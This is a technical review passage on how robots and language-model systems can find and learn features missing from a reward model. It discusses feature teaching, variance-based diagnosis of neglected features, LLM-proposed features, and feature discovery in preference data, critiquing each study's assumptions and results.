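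$$w^* \cdot [\Phi(\xi_T) - \Phi(\xi_L)] \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w^* \rVert\,\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho\, D.$$

Better demonstrations and more practice shrink $\varepsilon$ but don't affect $\rho D$, so Haug and colleagues conclude that a teacher who only gives demonstrations can't in general guarantee a good result. If the person demonstrates route C and the robot responds with A, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sigma$ is 1 and $D$ is about 1.73, so the loss can be at most about 1.74. The actual loss is 0.992.

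To lower the risk, the teacher adds features to the learner's worldview. In each round, the teacher picks from a fixed list the feature that reduces the risk most. For a robot that starts with no features in the coffee example, the choice looks like this:

| Feature taught first | Teaching risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| Laptop clearance | 1.28 |
| Speed | 1.02 |
| Clearance from the person | 0.82 |

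The teacher begins with clearance from the person, then teaches speed, which brings the risk down to 0.2, and ends with laptop clearance. When the features are separate, as here, the rule amounts to teaching those with the largest weights first.

The list has to be fixed because a teacher who could supply any feature would supply $w^*$ itself, which would tell the learner the whole reward in one step. FERL has no such restriction. In principle, someone could try to teach the whole reward with one trace, starting where they are least happy with the arm and ending where they are happiest. But they would then have to balance speed, the laptop and their own comfort in one movement. FERL avoids this difficulty by teaching features one at a time.

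The rule is of limited use to a robot deciding what to ask. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, which the robot is trying to learn, and a feature list that already includes the missing one. The teacher also has to know what the robot can see. Even a teacher who knew all this might choose badly, because the risk doesn't depend on which behaviours are possible. If the person cared most about keeping the arm away from the stove, they would teach that first under the rule, even in a kitchen where no route goes near it.

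### What the person has to know and show

FERL assumes that people know what they were correcting, which is reasonable for someone who has just pushed a cup away from a laptop. But in the user study, the researchers named each feature and showed participants a picture of it before asking them to teach it. Whether people can teach a feature they have felt only as mild unease is untested. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of something a person might care about without knowing how to demonstrate it.

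The person also has to be able to put the arm where the feature is strongest. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, the expert started with the cup upside down. To teach closeness, someone has to hold the arm right in front of a person. Ngui and colleagues let users do this with a virtual robot in extended reality, where nothing can spill on anyone. Even with a virtual robot, a rule such as never crossing a line has no gradual path from strong to weak, and Bobu and colleagues expect that people would find such constraints cumbersome to teach.

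A robot can learn from a trace only what it measures. The network's only inputs were positions and orientations, so a fast and a slow pass went through the same states, and the network could not learn that the arm should move slowly near people.

Ten copies of one trace teach the network about as much as one, so the teacher has to vary the traces. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop wherever it stands, the teacher has to move the laptop between traces, or the network may learn to avoid a spot on the table. Bobu and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, a way for the robot to help choose the traces. The robot would train several networks on the traces so far and ask for the next one to start where the networks' values differ most. This would let it choose questions about a feature while it was still learning what the feature meant.

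FERL also does not check whether the new feature is good before using it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could re-estimate its confidence with the enlarged set of features, or show the person a picture of what it has learned and let them reject it. A picture would have helped the novices, who saw their results only after they had taught all three features.

This teaching begins only when someone pushes the arm, so if the arm carries coffee over the laptop while its owner is in another room, the robot does not ask for a trace.

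## Finding the features that past teaching neglected

A robot can also look for gaps in its teaching before anything goes wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who has guided an arm with a cup of coffee across a table several times. The person kept the cup upright every time but passed the laptop at a different distance on each run. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop. Or they do care, but were busy watching the cup. Merker and colleagues describe both cases with one model, which gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

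$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

The parameter $\beta_i$ represents how much care the person took over feature $i$. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$, which is zero if the feature doesn't matter to the person or if they weren't paying attention to it. More demonstrations of the same kind can't tell these two cases apart, so the robot has to ask, and it first needs to work out which features to ask about.

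### Variation as a sign of neglect

When people pay attention to a feature, they tend to keep its value similar across demonstrations, while the values of features they neglect vary more. The robot therefore computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. Whether a variance is high depends on the feature's units, the table layout and the task, so the researchers simulate how much variance to expect.

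For every subset of the features, a simulated person gives 20 demonstrations, attending closely to the features in the subset ($\beta_i = 80$ for the robot arm) and ignoring the rest ($\beta_i = 0$). The program draws ten of the 20 at random, records the variance of each feature, and repeats this 500 times. The results give two reference distributions for each feature's variance, one from simulated people who attended to the feature and one from those who didn't. Chi-squared curves fit both distributions well enough to serve as formulas for them.

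Let $P_1(\sigma_i^2)$ be the probability of the observed variance if the person attended to feature $i$, and $P_0(\sigma_i^2)$ the probability if they did not. The probability that $U$ is the set of features they neglected is then

$$P(U \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(U) \prod_{i \in U} P_0(\sigma_i^2) \prod_{i \notin U} P_1(\sigma_i^2),$$

and the robot picks the most probable set.

Suppose the robot has seen ten demonstrations and has features for clearance from the laptop, the person and an apple. For simple arithmetic, assume each feature has a variance of about 1 when people attend to it and about 4 when they don't, with chi-squared curves for ten demonstrations.

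| Clearance from | Observed variance | Odds that the person neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1.2 | 1 to 9 |
| Person | 3.5 | about 260 to 1 |
| Apple | 4.0 | about 1,400 to 1 |

If the robot considers only the laptop and the person, four sets of features are possible. The set containing only clearance from the person gets 90 per cent of the probability, and the set containing both gets 10 per cent.

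The formula multiplies the features' probabilities, so unless the prior $P(U)$ links them, the best set consists of the features that are each more likely than not to have been neglected. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. A wide swing around the person may also take the cup away from the laptop, and the robot would then count one habit as two pieces of evidence.

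### Steady for the wrong reason

A feature can also stay constant because nothing in the demonstrations changed it. If the laptop sat in the far corner of the table every time, its distance from the cup would hardly vary, and the robot would conclude that the person had paid attention to that distance. Merker and colleagues list poor coverage of this kind among the causes of underspecification, but they simulate only the case where a person ignores a feature.

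An older method of learning from demonstrations guards against this mistake. In *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations*, Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues taught a robot arm to grate vegetables. They treated a variable as important only if it changed a lot within a demonstration and changed the same way each time, as the force on the grater does. They scored each variable by subtracting its variance across demonstrations from its variance over a stretch of time, so the robot would learn nothing from a laptop in the far corner.

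However, the same standard would miss the cup's angle, which also stays constant, though here because the person is holding the cup level. Neither rule distinguishes a value that someone kept steady from one that nothing disturbed. Moving the laptop between demonstrations would help.

### Filtering out the apple

The apple in the example shows the strongest sign of neglect, because a feature that nobody cares about varies freely. Without a further check, the robot would use its first request on the apple. Merker and colleagues therefore ask a language model, GPT-5.2, about each feature in turn. They give it a description of the task and a list of all the features, and ask whether a typical human would consider the feature in question necessary. They instruct it to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and no if in doubt.

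The test of this filter used an arm with four features that mattered (laptop, table, person and the cup's tilt) and four that did not (apple, bowl, fork and marker). With the filter, the method matched or outperformed requests about randomly chosen features in every combination tested.

The filter relies on what people typically want. If the bowl is an heirloom and its owner wants the cup kept away from it, the model will probably label the bowl irrelevant. The robot then leaves the bowl out of the diagnosis, even if the robot has a good feature for it and the owner's demonstrations gave little information about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask the person whether the uncertain features matter before requesting demonstrations.

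### Asking for another demonstration

After the diagnosis, the robot tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks them to demonstrate the task again, focusing on that distance. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together but gives them different rationality parameters. For an underspecified feature, $\beta_i$ is low in the old demonstrations and high in the new ones, and for every other feature it is the reverse. Otherwise, the robot would keep inferring from the old demonstrations that the laptop hardly matters.

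In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features, then up to five more on request. The researchers used the true reward to score the 20 test movements that the learned reward ranked highest. When the first ten demonstrations neglected one feature, the method did better than random requests, whichever feature it was. When they neglected two, it still did better, by an amount that depended on the pair.

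When the simulated person neglected height above the table, the robot's movements still scored well from the start, because people who attended to the other three features happened to keep the cup low as well. The diagnosis measures how well past teaching covered a feature, not whether knowing more about it would change the robot's behaviour.

Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a mug. In one condition the robot simply asked for demonstrations. In another it first showed how it would do the task, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about. The average change in reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst test movements, was as follows:

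| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its own movement first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature but weights all demonstrations alike | −0.017 |

The gain is small, and the last row shows that it depended on the weighting. Naming the feature and then treating all the demonstrations alike did no better than asking without guidance. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has named a feature, since otherwise it can't know what the person was attending to. That is fair, but it means much of the measured benefit came from the robot's assumptions about the demonstrations rather than from better demonstrations.

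When the robot named a feature, participants reported concentrating on it and handled the other features more loosely. After watching the robot's own movement, they often misidentified its mistake. But they disagreed about what the request meant. Some kept the mug as far from the laptop as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than they had been without guidance. In the task about distance to a person, the spread between participants on that feature rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. If the robot had pooled their demonstrations and repeated its diagnosis, the feature it had just asked about would have looked more neglected than before.

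### Reshaping the belief before asking

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show several things at once. In their second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot ask comparison queries chosen using the diagnosis.

The standard method takes its belief straight from the demonstrations. That belief can be confidently wrong about an underspecified feature, and information gain then steers the questions elsewhere. So the researchers first approximate the belief with a Gaussian, a bell curve over the weights, and then edit it in three blocks:

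- For well-taught features, they keep the mean and the spread that came from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, they discard both and leave the belief flat, so that only the person's answers determine these weights.
- For irrelevant features, they centre the belief on zero. They ask the language model ten times whether the feature matters, and the more often it says no, the narrower they make the belief.

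All weight vectors must have a length of at most 1, which keeps the flat part within bounds.

The coffee robot's three clearances show how this changes which questions the robot asks. Suppose the person neglected their own distance from the cup while demonstrating, and the arm happened to stay away from the apple. The robot would then be fairly sure that distance to the person hardly matters and less sure that it should avoid the apple. The table gives the information gain from comparing two routes that differ by one unit in a single clearance, with a rationality parameter of 1.

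| Clearance from | Weight according to the demonstrations | Information gain (bits) | Weight after reshaping | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Person | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.002 | anything from −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.037 |
| Apple | 0.3 ± 0.15 | 0.004 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.002 |

Before reshaping, the best question is about the apple. Afterwards, the best question is about the person, by a factor of about 20. The rule for choosing questions hasn't changed, but nearly all of the robot's uncertainty now lies in one weight. (The limit of 0.8 follows from the maximum length of 1, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$.)

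A learner that kept the unedited belief but chose questions by what they would reveal about the flagged weights recovered the true reward more slowly than one with the reshaped belief. A learner that shrank only the irrelevant weights did better than the standard one but worse than the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding the robot's wrong conclusions about the underspecified features.

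### Gains in simulation

The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a pointed utensil near a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that did not. Leaving one or two of the relevant features underspecified gave 20 configurations across the two scenes. On average, the reshaped belief led to 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

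These gains depend on a correct diagnosis. If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good evidence and starts with an average weight of zero on something that matters. In the coffee scene this happened with height above the table, and the robot began well behind a version that had the correct diagnosis. It could catch up only by asking questions that the demonstrations had already answered. The robot doesn't revise its diagnosis as answers come in, and Merker and colleagues leave that for future work.

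### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also explain each question by naming the feature it is uncertain about and asking the person to focus on it. The answer model then sets $\beta_i$ to zero for every other feature.

In simulations with one underspecified feature, the explanations helped over the first few questions, but the reward then peaked and declined. The coffee robot shows why. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.6 for the laptop and 0.4 for their own clearance. The robot asks them to consider only their own clearance, and they keep choosing the route that passes farther away. Each such answer is more probable under a larger weight on their clearance, so the robot's estimate of that weight rises. If it reaches 0.9, the weight on the laptop can be at most 0.44, because the length of the weight vector is limited. The robot will then give up two units of laptop clearance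 to gain one unit of clearance from the person, though the person would give up only two-thirds of a unit.

An ordinary question could prevent this. The robot might show one route that is better for the laptop and another that is better for the person by the same amount. Someone with these weights would usually choose the first. But a person who has agreed to ignore the laptop will choose the second, so the robot learns nothing about the balance between the two. Merker and colleagues suggest naming more features as the robot becomes more certain of the new weight, but have not tested when to do so.

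With the unedited belief, explanations were worse than no explanations in all four simulated settings. The answers carried no information about the irrelevant features, so they never directly corrected a mistaken weight on something like the apple.

### Twelve people with the right diagnosis

In a test with real people, twelve participants watched pairs of simulated movements and answered ten questions in each task, with and without the reshaped belief and with and without explanations. Both the reshaped belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than either did alone. Explanations helped even with the unedited belief, although that combination had done badly in simulation.

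This is probably because the simulated people already weighed every feature exactly as the assumed formula specified, even without an explanation, so an explanation could only remove information from their answers. Real people comparing two moving arms may overlook a difference in distance unless someone points it out. The study also stopped at ten questions, so it could not show whether a decline would have followed. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which is the same problem of balance.

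Participants found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better when given an explanation, though they did not clearly prefer having one. They reported far less physical effort than the people who had guided the real arm in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a scale of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, as they had in the study with the real arm. In both studies, the flawed demonstrations at the start came from a fixed set, not from the participants, and in the second study a simulated person had produced them. The participants were also told the four objectives, so the researchers had assigned the true reward. The studies therefore show that people can make good use of a correct diagnosis. Inferring the diagnosis from variance has been tested only on simulated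 people, who neglected features in exactly the way the robot assumes.

### Diagnosing a failure with the user's help

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) begin after the robot has visibly failed. In their example, a factory trains the robot's policy, a network that turns camera images into actions, on ceramic and metal mugs. The robot crashes when a user asks for a glass one. The user sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused it.

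The user first demonstrates the correct movement once. The program then edits the scene, changing concepts such as an object's colour or shape, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest number of edits that makes the policy act as the user did:

$$\min_{\text{edits}}\; (\text{number of concepts changed}) \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{edited}} - a_t^{\text{user}}| < \epsilon \;\text{ at every step } t.$$

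If the robot would have fetched a ceramic mug correctly, the material is the likely cause of the failure. The program shows the user this successful version beside the failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the program makes a copy of the demonstration with each available material and retrains the policy on the copies. If the user says yes, perhaps because they regard a glass vessel as a cup rather than a mug, it makes no copies.

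In a study with 20 people and three simulated tasks, participants identified the cause significantly more accurately when they saw the edited version than when they saw only the failure. The advantage was largest in the task with the most concepts, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. In an earlier pilot with five people, nobody picked out the relevant concepts better than chance without such help. Two listed too many concepts as a precaution, and three left some out because they did not imagine the scene looking different.

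The participants also distinguished the cause of a failure from details they wanted the robot to ignore. For example, when the task specified a blue object, they correctly rejected the change to a red one 79 per cent of the time. A language model predicting what typical people want could not have made that distinction for a particular user.

### When the feature is not on the list

Both methods by Merker and colleagues explicitly assume a list of candidate features $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_k$. The robot computes $k$ variances, compares subsets of the $k$ features and edits a belief over $k$ weights. A feature missing from the list has no variance to compute and no weight whose belief the robot could flatten. The proof about behaviours that match on every listed feature also applies to the reshaped belief.

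A missing feature can also produce a false diagnosis of neglect. Suppose the coffee robot has only speed and laptop clearance as features, and the person gives ten demonstrations. In five, they are sitting beside the direct route and guide the arm along the slow detour F. In the other five, they are across the room and use the fast route A. They care about speed each time and give it up only to keep hot coffee off themselves. The robot records speeds of 1 on route A and 0.2 on route F, with a variance of 0.18 across the ten demonstrations. The variance would have been zero if the person had always taken route A. The robot may well conclude that they were careless about speed and ask for demonstrations that focus on it. Any one of the five detours alone would have brought its situational confidence down to zero, so it would make sense to check situational confidence before looking for neglect.

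Peng and colleagues assume less, requiring only that their list of visual concepts contain some of the possible causes. They told participants that the list might not contain the right one. In each task, some failures had a cause outside the list, such as a goal that had moved to another corner, and the correct answer was then "none". The search also gives evidence that the cause is missing from the list when it finds no edit that makes the policy act as the user did. But the robot gains no new concept from this. It can train on the user's one demonstration, but it has no information about which variations of that demonstration would also be correct.

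Some features are on the list but measure the wrong thing. Merker and colleagues also ran their method on an arm that carried a knife around a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The stove feature was the distance from the gripper to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as a comfortable distance away. After ten questions, their method had learned a much better reward for the stove by this measure than the standard method had, yet some of the two robots' movements looked less different than the scores suggested. The diagnosis can show that the demonstrations gave little information about a feature, but not that the feature is a poor measure of what the person is worried about.

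The two papers become more useful once someone has added the missing feature, for example by teaching it with traces. If the robot recorded where the person was sitting, it can compute the new feature for all the old demonstrations and run the diagnosis again. In the ten demonstrations above, the cup stayed well clear of the person every time, even though the person had moved. The robot would learn from these demonstrations to keep the cup away from the person, and would not need to ask. If the old demonstrations varied widely on the new feature, the robot could start with a flat belief over that feature's weight and ask about it first.

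## Language models as the source of candidate features

The methods described so far rely on a person to supply a missing feature by defining it, guiding the arm or moving the laptop. Language models have learned from a vast amount of text that includes complaints about spilt coffee, noise and strangers who stand too close. A program can therefore prompt a language model for candidate features, either before the first question or when the robot's current features fail.

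### Asking what the robot got wrong

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, have a language model propose a feature when the robot's current ones can't account for what a person demonstrated. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. It fits weights to the demonstrations and finds the best movement under those weights.
2. It compares that movement with the person's own and stops if the two are close enough.
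3. Otherwise, it gives the language model GPT-4o both movements as lists of positions, along with a description of the task and the scene. It asks for the one feature that best explains what the person did better. The prompt names the features the robot already has and requests a different one.
4. It asks GPT-4o for code that computes the new feature from the robot's raw measurements, and adds the feature to the list.

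The coffee robot would plan route A, and the person would guide the arm along C. GPT-4o would receive both paths and the positions of the laptop and the person, and its output would probably include the distance to the person as a feature. With that feature on the list, the robot could learn to take C.

In one set of tests, the researchers hid one feature at a time from a simulated arm that carried a coffee cup. They scored the movements it then chose with the true reward, from 0 for the worst possible movement to 1 for the best. The baselines were a learner that used the raw measurements, a random choice of movement, and two methods that asked GPT-4o for everything at once without showing it a mistake. One of those two took only features from GPT-4o and learned the weights from the demonstrations, while the other took the weights from GPT-4o as well. These are the scores when the arm had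 to reach a new goal:

| Hidden feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists features | GPT-4o lists features and weights | Raw measurements | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

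ALGAE did better than the method that asked for a list of features in every row, so showing the model a mistake helped. Without seeing a mistake, GPT-4o tended to propose many irrelevant features. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, the gap between ALGAE and the better of the two prompting methods widened, because the room was cluttered and GPT-4o had included the robot's position relative to every object in it. This fits Tien and colleagues' earlier finding that irrelevant inputs hurt a robot that maximises its learned reward.

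The paper claims an advantage on every feature, but in the last row its method does no better than taking both features and weights from GPT-4o. The two methods also tied, at 0.53, when the person had moved instead of the goal. Each score comes from only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

A more serious problem is how ALGAE decides when to stop. In the simulations, it measured the distance between the two movements using the true features, including the hidden one. Routes A and C are 1 unit apart by that measure, but only 0.01 apart by the robot's own features, speed and laptop clearance. A robot using its own features would therefore conclude that it had already matched the person and never consult GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues say that a person should ideally judge whether the movements match, but they have not tested this.

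*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to guess a person's hidden preference from a change in their behaviour. The model can ask the person directly when it is uncertain.

### Turning instructions into weights

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to start the learner off with a sensible belief and to help choose its questions. One of their learners plans driving routes. Its features are ten named concepts, such as time, safety and scenery, and a separate model scores each route on each concept. The user might write that they are taking the family for a weekend drive and are in no hurry. The language model converts this into several guesses at the weights, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(n)}$, and the learner's belief becomes

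$$b(w) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid w)\; \exp\Big(-\frac{\beta_l}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{distance}(w, w^{(j)})\Big),$$

where $\beta_l$ sets how far the learner trusts the guesses. Weights close to them start out more probable, and the answers to comparison queries then shift the belief. The user can also explain an answer, and the language model takes the explanation into account when it guesses again.

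The baseline, B-REX, learned from comparisons alone. On household tasks in a small grid world, after five answers, it predicted 82 per cent of new preferences correctly, while MAPLE with a small open model, Mistral-7B, predicted 92 per cent. MAPLE's plans also fell short of the best plan by about half as much (0.67 against 1.40). With GPT-4o-mini, however, MAPLE predicted 83 per cent correctly and its plans fell short by 3.90. GPT-4o-mini had produced badly wrong weights for some instructions. As with the feeding robot, accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of how good the resulting behaviour would be. On the routing task, the baseline's accuracy approached MAPLE's as the answers accumulated, so the user's words mattered most at the start.

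Mahmud and colleagues rank the possible questions by

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - \max\{P(A \text{ over } B \mid w),\, P(B \text{ over } A \mid w)\}\big].$$

This score is highest when every hypothesis gives both routes an even chance of being chosen, so a pair of identical routes would rank first, as it does under volume removal. This is probably why the simulated user could answer only 43 per cent of the top-ranked route questions, compared with 64 per cent of random ones. MAPLE therefore has a language model judge from the user's earlier complaints whether they could answer each top question, and asks the first one judged answerable.

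How much this helps depends on how reliable the judge is. If a share $a$ of the candidates is answerable, and the judge passes a share $Y_1$ of the answerable ones and rejects a share $Y_0$ of the others, the share of answerable questions among those that pass is

$$\frac{a\,Y_1}{a\,Y_1 + (1-a)(1-Y_0)}.$$

For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the routing task, $Y_1$ was 0.72 and $Y_0$ was 0.62. With $a = 0.43$, the formula gives 0.59, and the measured value was 0.58. The filter undid most of the damage from the ranking, but the user could still answer fewer questions than if the learner had picked them at random. With Mistral-7B as the judge, $Y_0 + Y_1$ was 0.95, and filtering with any judge whose sum is below 1 lowers the share of questions the user can answer.

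MAPLE's list of concepts never changed in these experiments. The grid-world list includes a personal rule, not putting things on the left-hand chairs, but the researchers added it themselves. None of the ten driving concepts measures gentle braking or winding roads, so if the carsick passenger explained their problem, the language model would have to express it as weights on concepts like safety and time. Mahmud and colleagues treat instructions that the concepts can't capture as outside the scope of their work, though they suggest that the language model could add concepts while it produces the weights.

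### A list written for each topic

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes the whole list of candidate features before the first question. The system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person wants to read. GPT-4 receives a general description of the topic, proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each answer option contains two of the ten features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. OPEN picks the pair with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an invented article for each option.

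The ranking affects which questions the system asks. The system multiplies the spread of its starting belief about the feature in position $i$ by $1.2 - 0.12i$, so the last feature begins with at most a tenth of the spread of the first. When the options are close, a question's information gain is roughly proportional to the square of that spread. A question about the last feature would therefore start with about a hundredth of the score of a question about the first, even for someone who chooses articles mainly by the last feature.

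About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real newspaper articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, and its questions led to better predictions than comparison questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same ten features. People revealed their preferences much less accurately when they had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves, without GPT-4's wording and examples, so GPT-4 contributed more than the list of features.

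Handa and colleagues kept the feature list fixed during the conversation. They suggest that a system could look for new features when its uncertainty rises. That trigger would miss the coffee robot's problem, because the answers the robot received made it more certain. Low situational confidence would be a better signal.

### Letting the model interview the person

A language model can also ask questions that the person answers in their own words, without using a list of candidate features. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a topic and the conversation so far, and asked it for the next question. After five minutes, GPT-4 read the whole conversation and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. The system has no explicit reward function, so the person can mention anything.

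The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. In the three interview conditions, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up difficult cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing examples, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of subjects.

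The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic. For the articles, open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than labelled examples. With 20 to 30 people in each group, many of the other differences were too small to be conclusive. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated.

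That last result is the most relevant to missing features because it suggests that a question can help people notice their own concerns. People describing their preferences unprompted often leave things out or get them wrong. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

Handa and colleagues tested open-ended questions against comparisons. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. But the best result overall came from combining OPEN's comparisons with OPEN's own predictions. The researchers could not combine open-ended answers with those predictions because the weighted sum cannot take free text. They also found that people's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly.

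MAPLE's results seem to contradict this last finding, because the user's instructions alone were almost enough to learn the relative weights. But its simulated users wrote from templates built on the true weights, whereas real people often misjudge how much each thing matters to them. It may work best to let people name their concerns in words and to learn the weights from their choices.

A language model interviewer can also miss what people tell it. One of Handa's participants complained that the chatbot had missed much of their input "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept asking the same question. Neither study tested whether interviews reveal concerns that a good list would have missed. Both used GPT-4, so newer models may well interview better.

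### Features hidden in preference data

Records of past choices are another source of candidates. In *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), the learner predicts an evaluator's overall judgement from scores on a list of criteria. It can fit any function that never falls when a score rises, but its predictions on real data still differed substantially from the actual judgements. The paper infers that much of the variation cannot be explained by any function of the criteria, and suggests adding non-numerical features. However, inconsistent evaluators would produce similar errors.

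Some methods ask a language model to explain people's choices one at a time. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. For each choice, a model lists preferences that could explain it, both in detail and in general terms. In one case, a detail about a single-line function in a piece of code became a general preference about conciseness. This keeps the list manageable, but a programmer who likes single-line functions and doesn't otherwise care about length would be recorded as preferring conciseness in general. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also derives written principles from preference data, then tests them by having language models use them to judge the answers.

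By contrast, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* uses five fixed dimensions, such as style and tone, with five options in each. A language model must pick one option per dimension for each choice a person makes. If a person chose an answer only because it was correct, the record will still contain a style-related reason.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features without specifying any beforehand. They represent each answer as a list of numbers and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. They describe the patterns in words and keep those that predict which answer people preferred. The paper reports that, across seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the signal about people's preferences.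 In this kind of method, a language model's only role may be to name the patterns. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a pattern and describes what they have in common.

New features can capture a high share of the signal without predicting choices that an older list got wrong, because the two sets may overlap. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), a model with 50 extracted features gave large weights to "is longer and more detailed" and "is structured with clear, distinct sections", which most engineers would have listed anyway. But on one of the paper's two datasets, the feature with the largest weight was "conveys surprise or unexpectedness", which is much less obvious. A direct test would fit one model on the older features and another on both sets, then compare their predictions on new choices.

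The best evidence of an unexpected feature comes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where Movva and colleagues found that users tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, often in favour of toxic ones. Someone who listed features based on the usual aims of such datasets, helpfulness and harmlessness, would not have included a preference for toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 per cent without reducing general performance, so the feature had affected what models learned from the data.

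*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tests its method on made-up cover letters for job applications, in which the researchers planted known features. The method, which combines a language model with a statistical model of choice, recovered every planted feature. A language model prompted with the whole dataset or a sample of it missed some features and merged others. In real preference data, the features that matter aren't known in advance, so a person who asks a chatbot to list them won't know what it has left out.

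### Unusual concerns

All these sources favour concerns that many people share. Suppose one rater in a hundred always prefers answers without idioms, because they are reading in a second language, and nobody else minds either way. Answers without idioms then win 50.5 per cent of the comparisons in which the two answers differ in this respect. It would take about 40,000 such comparisons for that extra half a percentage point to reach two standard errors, more than all the conversations in the Chatbot Arena data. Ten choices by that one rater, all going the same way, would be better evidence, since the chance of this is about 1 in 500 for a rater with no preference. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on one dataset by giving each annotator their own weights on some of the features. This helps only if a feature for idioms survives the earlier selection, which favours features that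 predict everybody's votes.

A language model's general knowledge is also biased towards what is common. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations agree with what the person wants, and the hidden features in their arm tests were all ones that a stranger would guess. Merker and colleagues rely on the same agreement when they use a language model to filter out irrelevant features. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people with different backgrounds. It imitated real participants well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread, where personal values matter most.

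Even people disagree about what is relevant. For *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers, three graduate students judged whether each of 20 attributes mattered in a given situation. An algorithm had marked half of the attributes as relevant. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.463, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they said yes about as often as no, any two agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Three people with similar training would therefore have written rather different lists, so a single list from a model can't match all of them.

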